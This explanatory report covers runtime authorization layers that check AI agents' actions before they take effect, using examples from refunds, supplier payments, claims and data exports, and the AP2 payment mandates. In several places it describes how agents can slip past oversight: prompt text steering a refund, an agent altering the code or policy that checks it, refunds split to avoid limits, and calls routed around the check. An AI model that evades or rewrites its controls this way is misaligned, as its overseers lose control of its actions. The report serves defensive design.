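# Runtime authorization of AI agent actions: what it adds to governance in payments, infrastructure, claims and customer data

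## What a runtime authorization layer is

A runtime authorization layer is software that sits between an AI agent and the systems the agent can change. It checks each action the agent proposes before the action takes effect, and allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person to review. Suppose a customer tells an online shop's AI support agent that a parcel never arrived, and the agent looks up the order and proposes refunding 400 dollars to the card on file. Without an authorization layer, the agent sends the payment service a structured request with the amount and card, the service recognises the shop's credential, and the money leaves. If the agent misread the order, the customer lied, or a sentence in the message steered the language model toward a larger sum, the shop finds out later, perhaps when someone reconciles the accounts.

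With a check, the request first reaches a second piece of software that holds the shop's refund policy. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives an example of such a policy. Every refund request must carry an amount, a currency and a reason code, and the software refuses the request if the amount exceeds the limit per transaction, the shop does not support the currency, or the code is not on the permitted list. If the limit is 250 dollars, the layer blocks the refund of 400 dollars and records the attempt and the reason for the refusal. It allows a refund of 200 dollars with a valid code even if the customer has already received the parcel, because none of the three conditions concerns delivery. Uchibeke, whose company APort Technologies develops the system in the paper, acknowledges that it does not defend against actions that stay within their authorized scope but have unintended effects.

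### Why a valid credential does not settle the matter

An agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. An action is a single tool call with its parameters, such as refunding 400 dollars to a particular card, rather than a general task such as handling refunds. The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts, such as the shop issuing the refund. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that still supplies much of the vocabulary, defines a principal as the entity to which a computer system grants authorizations, and therefore as its "unit of accountability". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly for every party whose authority matters to a tool call,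 including agents and the services they call. Limiting the term to people and organizations has the advantage that responsibility for missing money can be traced to one of them.

Authentication verifies who is making a request, and authorization determines whether the request is allowed. A credential, such as a password or an access token, works well for authentication but only roughly for authorization, because someone issued it before the action existed. When an administrator gave the support agent its token, nobody knew about this parcel. The token permits the agent to issue refunds, and it stays valid even if a colleague refunded the same order yesterday. Surapani and colleagues make the same observation about OAuth, the common standard for letting one service act on a user's behalf at another. An OAuth permission to send email does not specify the task, the recipient or the limits on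 the content.

Biometric Update's *Runtime authorization becomes the next layer of AI agent security* gives the usual example of an agent that may need to look things up in a live database but should not necessarily be able to delete records or export them without restriction. A read-only account would prevent the deletions without any new software. It is harder to control an agent when the same permission covers both the right action and the wrong one. For example, a refund to a customer whose parcel is lost and a refund to a customer who is lying involve the same tool, the same token and quite possibly the same amount. Narrowing the credential can't separate them, so the check has to examine the particular request and its circumstances at the time.

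Agents also separate roles that used to be combined. One person asks for the task, a model chooses the action, a program holds the credentials, and an outside service receives the request. Surapani and colleagues connect this to an old problem, the confused deputy, in which an intermediary uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. The shop's customer cannot issue refunds, but the agent can, and it reads the customer's message when choosing its next step. The payment service receives a genuine credential. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system should treat the model's output as an input to authorization and never as the authorization decision itself.

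### The older ideas underneath

The reasoning behind runtime authorization predates language models. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but the defences of the day mostly consisted of keeping outsiders out. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reports the conclusions of a panel that worried about malicious users who already have legitimate access. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the user behind that program may do. The list works like a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the permitted operations in the cells.

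Anderson requires the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough that people can analyse and test it completely. The report then finds that a computer in use at the time, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III, fails all three requirements. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, including when it handled input and output on a program's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is treated as the check, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several penetration exercises against the system had also succeeded, so it was not tamper-proof.

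The same requirements make a useful test for a layer around an agent:

- **Always invoked.** A layer that examines card refunds but never sees store credits covers only some of the ways in which the support agent can give money away. The share of consequential actions that pass through the check at all is its coverage, and a low figure makes everything else about the layer matter less.
- **Tamper-proof.** The agent must not be able to rewrite the policy that binds it, which is a practical worry where the agent's job is to change configuration files.
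- **Small enough to verify.** A page of written rules can meet this. A classifier, meaning a trained model that estimates whether an action is harmful, cannot meet it in Anderson's sense, since nobody can test it to completion, and one has to measure its error rates instead.

Uchibeke's system shows how hard the first requirement is to meet. Its check attaches to existing agent frameworks, and the paper assumes that the framework calls the check correctly every time, whereas Anderson required proof of this. Anderson's panel also held that a system built without security has little chance of acquiring it by retrofit. Whether that applies here is debatable, because a payment service that accepts no request without a fresh approval from the layer has changed its own design, which makes the layer more than an attachment. But the panel's view is a reason to ask how much of the surrounding system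 the buyer of a layer has also rebuilt.

Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from experience of this kind, and two of them matter most here. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. They extend this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and they are sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Least privilege means that every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This leaves fewer agent actions to check, since a support agent that cannot reach the payroll system, for example, needs no rule about payroll.

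Saltzer and Schroeder also describe separation of privilege, which they trace to an observation by the computer scientist Roger Needham in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, provided different people or programs hold the keys, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust can then open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way.

Accountants call this idea separation, or segregation, of duties. One clerk enters a new supplier in the books, and a different clerk approves payments to that supplier. The Washington State Auditor's Office, in *How to segregate duties to help comply with federal grant rules* (2026), expects readers to know the practice from cash receipts and payroll, and extends it to the administration of federal grants. The federal government's own rulebook, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), emphasizes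 preventive controls, which act before a loss occurs. It is published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. A runtime authorization layer applies the same division to software by having the agent propose an action and something else approve it. The division helps only to the extent that the approver is independent. If the reviewer sees only the agent's own summary of the case, a single mistake can cause both the wrong proposal and its approval.

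### Four workflows and what an error costs

The value of checking an action before it runs depends on whom a wrong action would harm and whether anyone could undo it. Four kinds of work, each with one consequential action, cover most of the range of harm and reversibility.

The first is a **transfer**, such as a finance agent paying a supplier's invoice of 48,000 dollars to a stated account. If the account is wrong, the paying firm bears the loss at first and the supplier goes unpaid. The firm can sometimes reverse the transfer, but this becomes less likely with every hour. Recovery depends on the payment method, how quickly someone notices, and whether the money is still in the receiving account.

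An infrastructure agent might make a **production database change**, which is a change to the database of the live system customers use. For example, it might delete a table that looked unused. This harms customers first, then the engineers who have to repair it. Engineers can often restore the table from a backup, but restoring last night's copy can lose data customers entered this morning, and it doesn't undo the hours of outage.

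An insurer's AI agent can make a **claim payout** that is too high or too low. Overpaying a water damage claim costs the insurer and, in small amounts, its other policyholders. Underpaying or refusing the claim costs the claimant. In principle, the insurer can correct either error later by paying the difference or asking for the money back, but an underpaid household may spend the winter under a leaking roof before the rest of the money arrives.

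Denying access unless a rule permits it is less safe for claims than for files on a shared computer. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend this default partly because a mistaken refusal is a safe failure that people detect quickly. In claims, the claimant detects the mistaken refusal and goes without the money until it is corrected, so a layer that stops or delays valid payouts also does harm.

The **customer-record export** is the hardest to undo. An agent writes 30,000 customer records to a file and sends it to an outside partner. This puts the people in the records at risk, though they never gave the agent its task and may not know that it exists. The firm can ask the recipient to delete the file, but it cannot be sure that no copy remains. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that few computer systems could control information after its release, and that the mechanisms for doing so were incomplete.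 They also considered the fallback of reliably recording that a leak has happened. In their example, an army that knows the enemy has its tactical plan can draw up another. Knowing about a leak helps less with customer records, because a customer can replace a card number but cannot change a date of birth.

A paper from half a century ago gives an early example of escalation, the practice of holding an action until a person has decided on it. In the example, an airline may prevent its reservation staff from printing passenger lists so that a law enforcement agency's request for one goes to the right level of management.

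If a mistake is easy to reverse, catching it the next day may be good enough. The export has to be checked before it runs, because a later check does little for the people whose data is in the file. The legal category of high risk does not necessarily follow this ordering.

### Governance, and the neighbouring controls

Governing an agent requires someone to assign its authority, something to constrain its actions, a lasting record of what it did, and a person or organization to answer for the result. A runtime authorization layer constrains actions directly and can also store a record of each decision. It does not assign authority. In Anderson's wording, the mechanism limits programs to the references that an external authority has authorized. Someone at the shop chose 250 dollars as the refund limit, and the layer will reliably enforce that limit even if it was a poor choice. Software also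 cannot answer for the result, although a good record can help identify who set the limit and who approved the exception.

Surapani and colleagues state a similar standard from the human side, under which every consequential action should be traceable to a human principal, stay within what that person delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. In a narrative review of 89 sources, they find that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions from end to end. This finding is a judgment about the literature, not a count of systems in use.

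Several other controls are easily confused with runtime authorization. A system prompt is the developer's standing instruction to the model, for instance never to refund more than 250 dollars. It influences which action the model proposes, but it cannot block a 400-dollar refund if the model proposes one anyway. Model training also influences proposals. It makes bad ones rarer, but as Uchibeke notes, it guarantees no individual output, and a firm can hardly retrain a model each time it changes its refund limit. An output filter inspects the text that the model produces for its readers, so it can miss an improper refund accompanied by a courteous message. Monitoring after the fact finds the refund only once the money has gone, but it is still useful because it can reveal patterns that no single decision shows, such as a refund rate that has doubled since March.

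Sandboxing is more closely related to runtime authorization. A sandbox limits the damage an agent's code can do by running it in an isolated environment. Uchibeke notes that it does not enforce business policy. If a sandbox permits connections to the payment service, it also permits the 400-dollar transaction. Runtime authorization also depends on sandboxing. Uchibeke cites NVIDIA security guidance that controls inside an application are insufficient, because the application cannot monitor what happens after it hands control to another process. The paper concludes that the two complement each other, which suits a company that sells one of them, but the reasoning is sound.

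Identity security companies have begun to address this gap. Biometric Update reported in July 2026 that Delinea, which sells tools for managing privileged accounts, was adding runtime authorization for agents to its platform, using technology from its acquisition of StrongDM. According to the company, the product analyses tool calls, database queries and cloud commands before they run, then allows them, blocks them or refers them to a person. Nuggets had recently introduced a comparable product. Neo, a startup that emerged with $100 million in funding, also offers to apply policies to agents' tool calls. The article relays the companies' own descriptions and cites no independent tests of the products.

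A vendor's own test would prove little. Anderson's panel, which had watched hired attackers probe the computers of its day, concluded that such attackers can reveal flaws, but that finding none does not show that the system is secure. A buyer would want an outsider to measure, in a real deployment, the layer's coverage, the share of wrong actions it lets through, and the share of legitimate ones it stops.

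## How an action is intercepted, judged and released

Suppose the online shop has since lowered its limit to 100 dollars per refund. A customer writes that a lamp arrived cracked, and the support agent proposes refunding the 90 dollars she paid. The layer has to intercept the request, verify who is behind it, gather the facts, apply the policy, reach a decision, release the refund and record what happened. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies what such software must do, but reports no measurements of a working system.

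### One refund from proposal to record

Interception begins when the agent's software sends a structured request and the layer receives it before the payment service does. Errico represents an action as a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts), which stands for the tool, the operation, the parameters, the identities behind the request, the session context and the time. Here the tool is the payment service, the operation is a refund, and the parameters are 90 dollars and a card.

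The layer then verifies identity. Errico asks for the identities of the person on whose behalf the agent acts, the service account it uses, and the particular agent and session, along with the permissions each holds at that moment. The layer must check that these are current and deny or flag any action whose identity it cannot verify. The shop would also want proof that the customer has logged in and that the order is hers, which no service account can supply.

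The layer then gathers the facts it needs to judge the request, including the price of the lamp, the delivery record, any earlier refund, and what the agent has read and done so far. Surapani and colleagues warn that a rule may end up relying on attributes produced by the model it is supposed to govern. If the agent's request states that the lamp cost 90 dollars, the layer should look up the order instead of accepting that figure.

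The layer now evaluates its policy. In Errico's scheme, each rule has a condition, a decision and a priority, and the priority is used to settle conflicts between rules. In his examples, a ban on deleting a database has priority 1000, and a ban on emailing outsiders after reading personal data has priority 100. The refund rule would check whether the amount is within the limit and whether the same order has already had a refund.

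The layer can make one of five decisions about a refund. It can allow the refund as proposed, deny it, or modify it, for instance by cutting it from 120 dollars to 100. It can also step up, which is AARM's term for escalating the refund to a person, or defer, which means holding the refund until missing information arrives. For example, if the courier's system is down and the layer cannot determine whether the lamp arrived, it can hold the refund until the courier's record is available, and software may then be able to settle the matter without a person. Errico also requires a deferral when two rules of equal priority conflict.

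In outline, the procedure looks like this:

```
handle(action):
    identity = verify(action)            # unverifiable -> DENY
    context  = past actions, trusted records, running totals
    decision = evaluate(policy, action, identity, context)
    record(action, identity, context, decision)

    ALLOW:    result = execute(action, one-time credential)
              record(result)
    DENY:     return the refusal and its reason to the agent
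    MODIFY:   handle(changed action)
    STEP_UP:  hold until a person decides; timeout -> DENY
    DEFER:    hold until facts arrive, then handle(action);
              timeout -> DENY
```

The outline sends a modified action through the check again. Errico does not require this, but it seems prudent, because a refund of 100 dollars can satisfy the limit and still break another rule. When an action is deferred, any action that depends on its result must also wait, while unrelated actions should go ahead. If too many deferred actions pile up in a session, the layer must deny new ones.

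If the layer allows the refund, the payment service still requires a credential. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a design in which the language model never holds that credential. The model can only propose actions, and a separate executor accepts only signed tokens from the layer. Each token has an expiry and identifies the exact action, a ceiling on its estimated cost, and the state of the data that the layer consulted. If a colleague refunds the same lamp before the token is used, the data no longer match, so the token fails and the layer has to check again or fall back on a safer option.

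Errico recommends credentials for single actions but does not require them. A product can therefore be AARM-compliant even if the agent keeps a standing key to the payment service. The layer then controls only the requests that pass through it.

Finally, the layer signs and stores a record, even when it refuses the action, since a run of refused refunds may be the first sign that something has gone wrong with the agent.

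AARM has some industry support. Vanta, which sells compliance software, describes donating it to an industry body, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* working group now develops it as an open specification. Airia (2026), a vendor, announced in August that its gateway conforms to AARM and described the gateway's enforcement as independently verified. Conformance shows a buyer that certain functions exist. Errico's test for interception is to write a rule that denies an action, submit a matching action, and confirm that it does not run, but this test cannot detect actions that never reach the layer.

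### Where to put the check

The decision point evaluates the policy, and the enforcement point lets the action through or stops it. These two components can be in different places. Errico describes four arrangements, and Surapani and colleagues describe six, but for most purposes the choice is between a hook inside the agent's software, a gateway in front of its tools, and the target system itself.

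A hook is code that runs inside the agent's program just before a tool call. It can read the customer's original message, the whole conversation, the agent's memory and, in some frameworks, the model's written reasoning. It can therefore compare a complaint about a lamp with a proposed refund for a sofa. It misses any call that takes another route through the program, including calls to tools that a developer adds later without connecting to the hook. Errico considers a hook easier to bypass than a gateway, because an ordinary bug or misconfiguration can leave a tool outside it.

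A gateway is a separate server that receives the agent's requests and forwards the permitted ones. Developers only have to change the address to which the agent sends its calls. The gateway has the full request and the tool's reply, and it can check each parameter against the format that the tool declares. It does not have the customer's message unless the agent's software passes it along. It also misses anything that travels by another path, such as a direct connection to the orders database or a command that the agent runs on its own machine.

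The payment service can also do the checking. Every card refund goes through it, whether the request comes from this agent, another agent or an employee, and it has a record of any earlier refund to the card for the same order. But Surapani and colleagues note that a check at this end often has only the identity of the credential holder, not the chain of people and programs that led to the call. A shop that rents its payment service may also be unable to install its own rules there.

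Surapani and colleagues describe a recurring trade-off between richer context close to the model and stronger control close to the resource. An operating-system monitor is an extreme case. Errico considers it the hardest arrangement to bypass, but it registers only network connections and file writes, and cannot identify one as part of a refund.

The shop can combine these approaches. A hook could forward the customer's message, a gateway could decide, and the payment service could reject any refund that lacks the gateway's token. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), whose author lists an address at the AI company Kamiwaza, argues for a single decision enforced at several points. A "reasoning plane" that holds the agent's plan and history makes the decision, and four planes that large firms already have (network, identity, endpoint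 and data controls) carry it out. The paper argues that if the four decided separately, each would judge on partial information, and all four could approve an action that the full history rules out. This seems right, but a mistake in the single decision would also spread to all four.

### Coverage, and what happens when the layer is down

Suppose the shop's agent issues 800 card refunds, 150 store credits and 50 replacement parcels a month. If only the card refunds pass through the gateway, coverage is 800 out of 1,000, or 80 per cent. If the check stops 95 per cent of the wrong actions it examines, and wrong actions are equally common in all three groups, the shop stops 0.80 × 0.95 = 76 per cent of all wrong actions. Perfect rules would raise this to 80 per cent. Routing the store credits through the gateway as well, under the existing rules, would raise it to about 90 per cent.

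The layer's records cannot show its coverage, because they omit actions that went elsewhere. The shop has to compare them with the payment ledger and the warehouse's dispatch list, and any refund without a matching decision went around the check. Tallam proposes a different measure, mediation coverage, which counts how many of seven points in the agent's working cycle the layer can interrupt, from forming a plan to sealing the record. A layer that acts only at the final tool call scores one in seven. This measure helps in comparing designs, but it would not reveal the missing store credits.

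Someone also has to decide whether the layer, when it breaks, fails closed and stops every action until it recovers, or fails open and lets actions through unchecked. Errico's core requirements forbid any fail-open mode that bypasses the policy, but his description of the hook calls the failure mode configurable and only recommends failing closed. A buyer should therefore ask which mode a vendor has built.

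Failing closed reduces availability because refunds stop whenever the authorization layer is down. If the payment service works 99.9 per cent of the time, refunds are unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Adding a layer with the same reliability and unrelated outages lowers combined availability to 99.8 per cent and raises downtime to about 86 minutes. If the layer also depends on an identity service and an orders database, each with 99.9 per cent availability and unrelated outages, the combined figure falls to 99.6 per cent and refunds are unavailable for nearly three hours a month.

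Three hours is a nuisance for the lamp, but it could be far more serious for an infrastructure agent whose proposed change would repair an outage, particularly if the same outage has taken down the layer. A firm can keep an emergency route for a named employee, which preserves the check on the agent, but somebody has to watch how that exception is used. For low-stakes actions, Tallam allows some controls to finish after the action runs and trigger a reversal if they fail, which only works when the firm can reverse the action.

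The time each check takes is a smaller problem, at least for written rules. Tallam reports decisions in single-digit microseconds, but measured them on a self-written implementation of the policy engine, not on a full system with a live agent. Comparing the meaning of an action with the original request requires another model, which Errico expects may add tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

### Four tests of independence

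The check's independence from the agent depends on whether it runs in a separate process, uses separate credentials, has a separate policy owner, and fails for different reasons.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that checks inside the agent's own process are "self-regulation", because nobody can audit, update or enforce them independently of the agent. A hook runs inside that process, so it counts as self-regulation however good its rules are. The problem is worse for an agent that can write and run code, since it may be able to alter the program that contains the check. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its authors are affiliated with the company Kyvvu.

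With separate credentials, the agent cannot make a payment without the authorization layer or edit the layer's policy. A gateway on a different machine does not provide this separation if the agent still has a working key to the payment service.

Who owns the policy also matters. If the support team is rewarded for closing complaints quickly and can raise the refund limit whenever it likes, enforcing that limit in separate software changes little. The finance department could own the limit instead. In Errico's design for agents that run on a vendor's servers, the customer owns the policy and the vendor operates the enforcement point, so the customer has to trust the vendor to check the policy on every call.

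Shared causes of failure are the hardest to detect, and can undo the other three. Suppose the agent proposes a wrong refund in 2 per cent of cases and the check misses 5 per cent of wrong refunds. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, 0.1 per cent of cases end in a wrong payment. But if both rely on the same faulty delivery record, and the check therefore misses 60 per cent of wrong refunds, wrong payments rise to 1.2 per cent of cases even though the agent makes no more errors. The same thing can happen when the check is itself a language model that reads the customer's message and is misled by the same false story.

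### Three refunds of 90 dollars

The layer described so far checks each action separately. Suppose the customer with the lamp asks for a 90-dollar refund on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, each time with a plausible reason. The layer allows all three because each is below the 100-dollar limit, and the shop pays out 270 dollars under a rule meant to keep refunds below 100.

The obvious remedy is a cumulative limit, which adds the proposed amount to what the shop has already paid the customer. Under a limit of 100 dollars per customer per month, the second request would bring the total to 180, and the layer would stop it. An honest customer with three broken lamps would hit the same limit, so escalating the second request makes more sense than refusing it outright.

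A cumulative limit needs a running total for each customer, order or card. Errico requires the layer to remember earlier actions within a session, which is not enough here because the three requests arrive on three days, probably in three sessions that each start with an empty history. Two agents could also check the total at the same moment, both find zero and both pay. Chen avoids this with a shared ledger that sets the amount aside in the same step as the check, so no two agents can spend the same remainder. Surapani and colleagues count limits on combined actions among the main remaining gaps.

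Chen's ledger holds more than money already spent. Before each action, the layer estimates how much more the action could lose than a safer alternative, and sets that sum aside from a fixed budget. After a number of actions, the remaining budget is

B = B₀ − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ),

where B₀ is the starting budget and each c is the sum set aside for one action. Each estimate has some chance of being too low. If those chances add up to at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α the losses never exceed the total set aside. The proof is simple, but the condition is demanding. Over 200 actions with an overall tolerance of 5 per cent, each estimate may be too low only 0.025 per cent of the time, and a shop with few past losses would struggle to establish that.

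Totals do not help when the risk depends on the order of actions. An agent may be allowed to read customer records and to email a business partner, but doing one after the other could leak data. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of the agent's identity, its path (the sequence of steps it has taken so far), the proposed next action and the state of the organization. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. An ordinary access rule is the special case that ignores the path. An instruction in the agent's prompt is not a policy in this sense because it does not evaluate paths.

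The example of a bank shows why the function should include the state of the organization. One agent works for the advisory side and another for the trading side, and the two sides must not share information about pending deals. The advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent, whose reply may contain related information. Neither agent has broken a rule by itself, so only a layer with access to both agents' histories could detect the problem.

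Tallam handles the leak by narrowing what the agent may do as it goes along. Once it reads a confidential document, it loses the ability to send anything outside the firm for the rest of the session. Errico also recommends, without requiring it, a numerical measure of drift from the original request. The layer turns the request and the proposed action into vectors that represent their meaning, and calculates

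d = 1 − cosine(request, action),

so that a larger d means a more distant action. Errico gives no universal threshold and no results. A necessary step may be worded very differently from the request, and a wrong refund may be worded very similarly, so this looks better suited to prompting a closer look than to deciding anything.

A third weakness arises when rules refer to tools by name. A rule that requires a person to approve large refunds does not cover store credits, free subscriptions or other ways of giving a customer something of value. Tallam proposes tying approval to the effect of an action. Every tool that can pass value to a customer is labeled "disburse-value", and the approval rule applies to that label. Similarly, adding an outsider to a meeting requires the same approval as emailing one, because the calendar invitation also sends information outside the firm.

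Tallam claims that an agent then cannot avoid approval by splitting a large refund into smaller ones. This is true if the rule is applied literally, because every labeled action goes to a person, even a five-dollar coupon. If the shop exempts small amounts, the three refunds of 90 dollars get through again. The shop therefore needs the label to identify which actions count toward a limit, and a running total to detect when they exceed it. Somebody also has to label every tool correctly, because the rule doesn't cover a tool whose label was forgotten.

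### What a monitor can enforce in principle

These remedies check what has happened so far and stop the next step if necessary. Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell, analyzed the limits of this method in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). His monitor follows a single execution of a program without information about its future, and can only halt the program before a step that would break the policy. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this must never happen". An execution that breaks such a rule does so at some finite point, and nothing that follows can repair the breach.

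A monitor that can only halt the agent can enforce the monthly limit of 100 dollars per customer, because one identifiable payment breaks it. It cannot enforce a rule that every valid refund eventually reaches the customer. However long she has waited, the money could still arrive tomorrow, so no finite record proves a breach, and halting the agent won't pay her. A deadline of 14 days would make a breach visible, but the monitor still could not prevent it, because the deadline can pass while the agent is halted. An insurer could therefore use such a monitor to block a payout that breaks a rule, but not to make the agent pay a valid claim.

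A monitor also cannot enforce some rules about information, because it can examine only one execution. For example, to check that nothing in one customer's file influences what the agent writes to another customer, it would have to compare the email with the one the agent would have written if the file had been different. Designers can substitute a stricter rule, such as Errico's ban on outside email after the agent reads personal data. A monitor can enforce that rule, but it will also stop emails that have nothing to do with the data.

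A layer that follows AARM is more powerful than Schneider's monitor, because a denial drops one action and lets the agent continue. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors of this kind in *Edit Automata* (2005). Their most capable monitor can suppress actions and insert new ones, so it can repair an execution instead of ending it.

Suppose every refund must have an entry in the accounts, and the agent normally pays first and writes the entry afterwards. A monitor that can only halt the agent must either block a legitimate refund or allow the payment without being able to ensure that the entry follows. A monitor that can edit the agent's actions can hold the payment until the agent writes the entry and then release both, or write the entry itself. It can therefore ensure that some required actions happen, which Schneider's monitor could not.

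The advantage of editing depends on knowing what to insert. The payment determines the content of an accounting entry, but no simple rule can produce a fair settlement of a water damage claim. Holding an action back also fails if the agent needs its result to continue. A monitor that edits still examines only one execution, so it cannot enforce the rule about influence between customers' files.

### Giving a refused action a safer substitute

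Because the layer can edit actions, it can replace one it would otherwise refuse with a substitute that may preserve the useful part of the work. A bare refusal leaves the agent with an unfinished task. Chen sorts actions into seven classes by whether anyone can reverse them and whether they move money or bind an outsider. Each class has a fixed substitute, which the layer uses when the budget cannot cover the original action. The layer tests the classes in the order below and applies the first that fits.

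| Class | What puts an action in it | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| External commitment | Binds a third party outside the system's control | Hand the request to a person |
| Large payment | Moves more money than a fixed cap | Draft for a person to approve |
| Small payment | Moves money up to the cap | None: the action runs |
| Destructive change | Overwrites or removes data irreversibly | Log entry describing the proposal |
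| Reversible change | Overwrites data that the system can restore | Dry run that lists what would change |
| Addition | Only adds data | None: the action runs |
| Reading | Changes no data | None: the action runs |

An agent that proposes deleting a database table would instead leave a note for the engineers, and the table would not be deleted. An agent that proposes correcting 500 addresses would produce a list of the old and new values. Applying the substitution twice gives the same result as applying it once, so the layer cannot keep replacing one substitute with another.

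The order of the tests reflects a judgment about harm. A supplier payment that also commits the firm to a contract counts as an external commitment, because Chen regards another party's obligation as harder to undo than a loss of money. The cap on small payments does not depend on the remaining budget, so a large refund still counts as large when plenty of budget is left. The scheme relies on accurate tool descriptions. If a developer marks a change as reversible but the backup is empty, the layer may allow the change based on a mistaken estimate.

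Small payments are the shop's weak spot. With a cap of 100 dollars, each 90-dollar refund falls into a class that runs without any substitute, and Chen's scheme sets aside nothing for it, so all three could go through without touching the budget. Chen says the layer must recognise a split refund as a single exposure before it calculates how much to set aside. If the three requests came on different days, each with its own reason, recognising them would depend on how well somebody had defined what counts as the same refund.

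## Payments and the limits of written rules

Written rules work better for payments than for most other things agents do. A transfer has a recipient, an amount and a date, and software can compare each with a stored value and get the same answer every time. The finance agent that proposes paying a supplier's $48,000 invoice shows how much these comparisons can prevent and what they don't cover.

### Rules for a supplier's invoice

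Suppose the firm lets the agent pay only accounts on a list, up to 50,000 dollars per payment and 120,000 dollars per day. The list has to include account numbers as well as company names, because the money goes to the account. Once the supplier's account is on the list, the layer allows any payment to it within the limits, so the agent should not be able to add accounts itself.

The limit per payment caps the cost of a single mistake. The daily limit, which is cumulative like the one on refunds, caps the total cost if the mistake is repeated. A third payment of 48,000 dollars in a day would bring the total to 144,000 dollars, which exceeds the daily limit, so the layer stops it.

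When each payee has a separate budget, adding a payee raises the total an agent can spend, as the payments company Dakota explains in its documentation. If an agent has 50,000 dollars for each of two suppliers, adding a third raises its total from 100,000 to 150,000 dollars, even though no individual budget has changed. Dakota therefore accepts a new payee only if the rule also caps the total amount or number of payments. Replacing a payee counts as adding one, while removing a payee is always allowed.

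An expiry date limits how long a forgotten permission stays usable. If permission to pay an invoice lapses after five days, the agent cannot use it months later. But the firm has to allow enough time for ordinary delays, such as public holidays, or some valid payments will be blocked.

Duplicate payments often start with a lost connection. The agent sends the 48,000 dollars, receives no reply and tries again, and the supplier gets 96,000. The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that the payment service stores with the first request. If a second request has the same identifier, the service returns the first result and makes no new payment. The identifier should come from the invoice, because generating a new one for each attempt would make a retry look like a new payment.

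### What a signed mandate proves

A firm can enforce these rules in its own software. But when an agent shops for a consumer, the merchant and the card company also need to know the limits, and they cannot see the consumer's settings. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to address this. In April 2026, PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reported that Google had donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. Google says version 0.2 added support for purchases that an agent completes while the buyer is away.

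AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the agent may do. Anyone who checks the signature can detect a later change to the text. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider (the company that supplies the buyer's payment credentials), the merchant's payment processor and the card network, if one is involved.

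If the buyer is present, the merchant first signs the basket. The agent then drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code with no language model. The buyer reads the mandates there, proves her identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and approves them. The trusted surface then signs both. Each mandate contains the same hash, a short code calculated from the merchant's signed basket, so approval to pay for one basket cannot be used for another.

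If the buyer will be away at the time of purchase, she approves "open" mandates in advance. These set the conditions for the purchase and name the agent's cryptographic key, so that no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable basket, it signs "closed" mandates for that basket with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider then check the closed mandates against the conditions in the open ones. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists conditions such as permitted payees, an amount range, a total budget and terms for repeated use. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample open mandate for a pair of limited-edition shoes, which lasts one hour.

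The merchant learns that the basket is the one it signed and that it meets the buyer's conditions on shops and items. The credential provider learns that the payment meets the buyer's conditions on money, and receives the basket's hash, which links the payment to the purchase. The agent may disclose to each of them only the conditions it needs. This verification must run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses a language model for everything else. AP2 therefore amounts to a set of written rules that several companies enforce.

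None of them establishes whether the purchase is what the buyer had in mind. The agent drafts the mandates from its own understanding of her request, and she has to spot any mistake on the screen. The documentation gives the example of a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price becomes an amount limit, but "close to the main stage" can be checked only if someone turns it into a list of acceptable tickets or defines a new type of condition for seating. If the agent leaves out the seating requirement and the buyer doesn't notice, two seats at the back for $900 satisfy everything she signed. A merchant that doubts it can meet the request can bring her back to confirm, but it would have no reason to do so if the mandate looked complete.

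It also matters whose key made the signature. AP2 lets the agent's provider sign with its own key after obtaining the buyer's consent. The merchant then has the provider's assurance that the buyer approved. This may be enough to complete a sale, but it is weaker evidence if the buyer later disputes the purchase with that same provider.

Protection against duplicate payments has a similar weakness. The agent must not reuse an open mandate until a receipt shows that the first attempt failed. AP2 relies on the agent to follow this rule, even though it elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. A credential provider therefore has good reason to keep its own list of the mandates it has accepted.

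### Fourteen models with and without a check

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) used a simulated bank to measure what a rule-based check adds to a model's own judgment. Uchibeke, whose company builds the check, designed, ran and analysed the study alone. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and others can recalculate the main results from the released data and analysis script.

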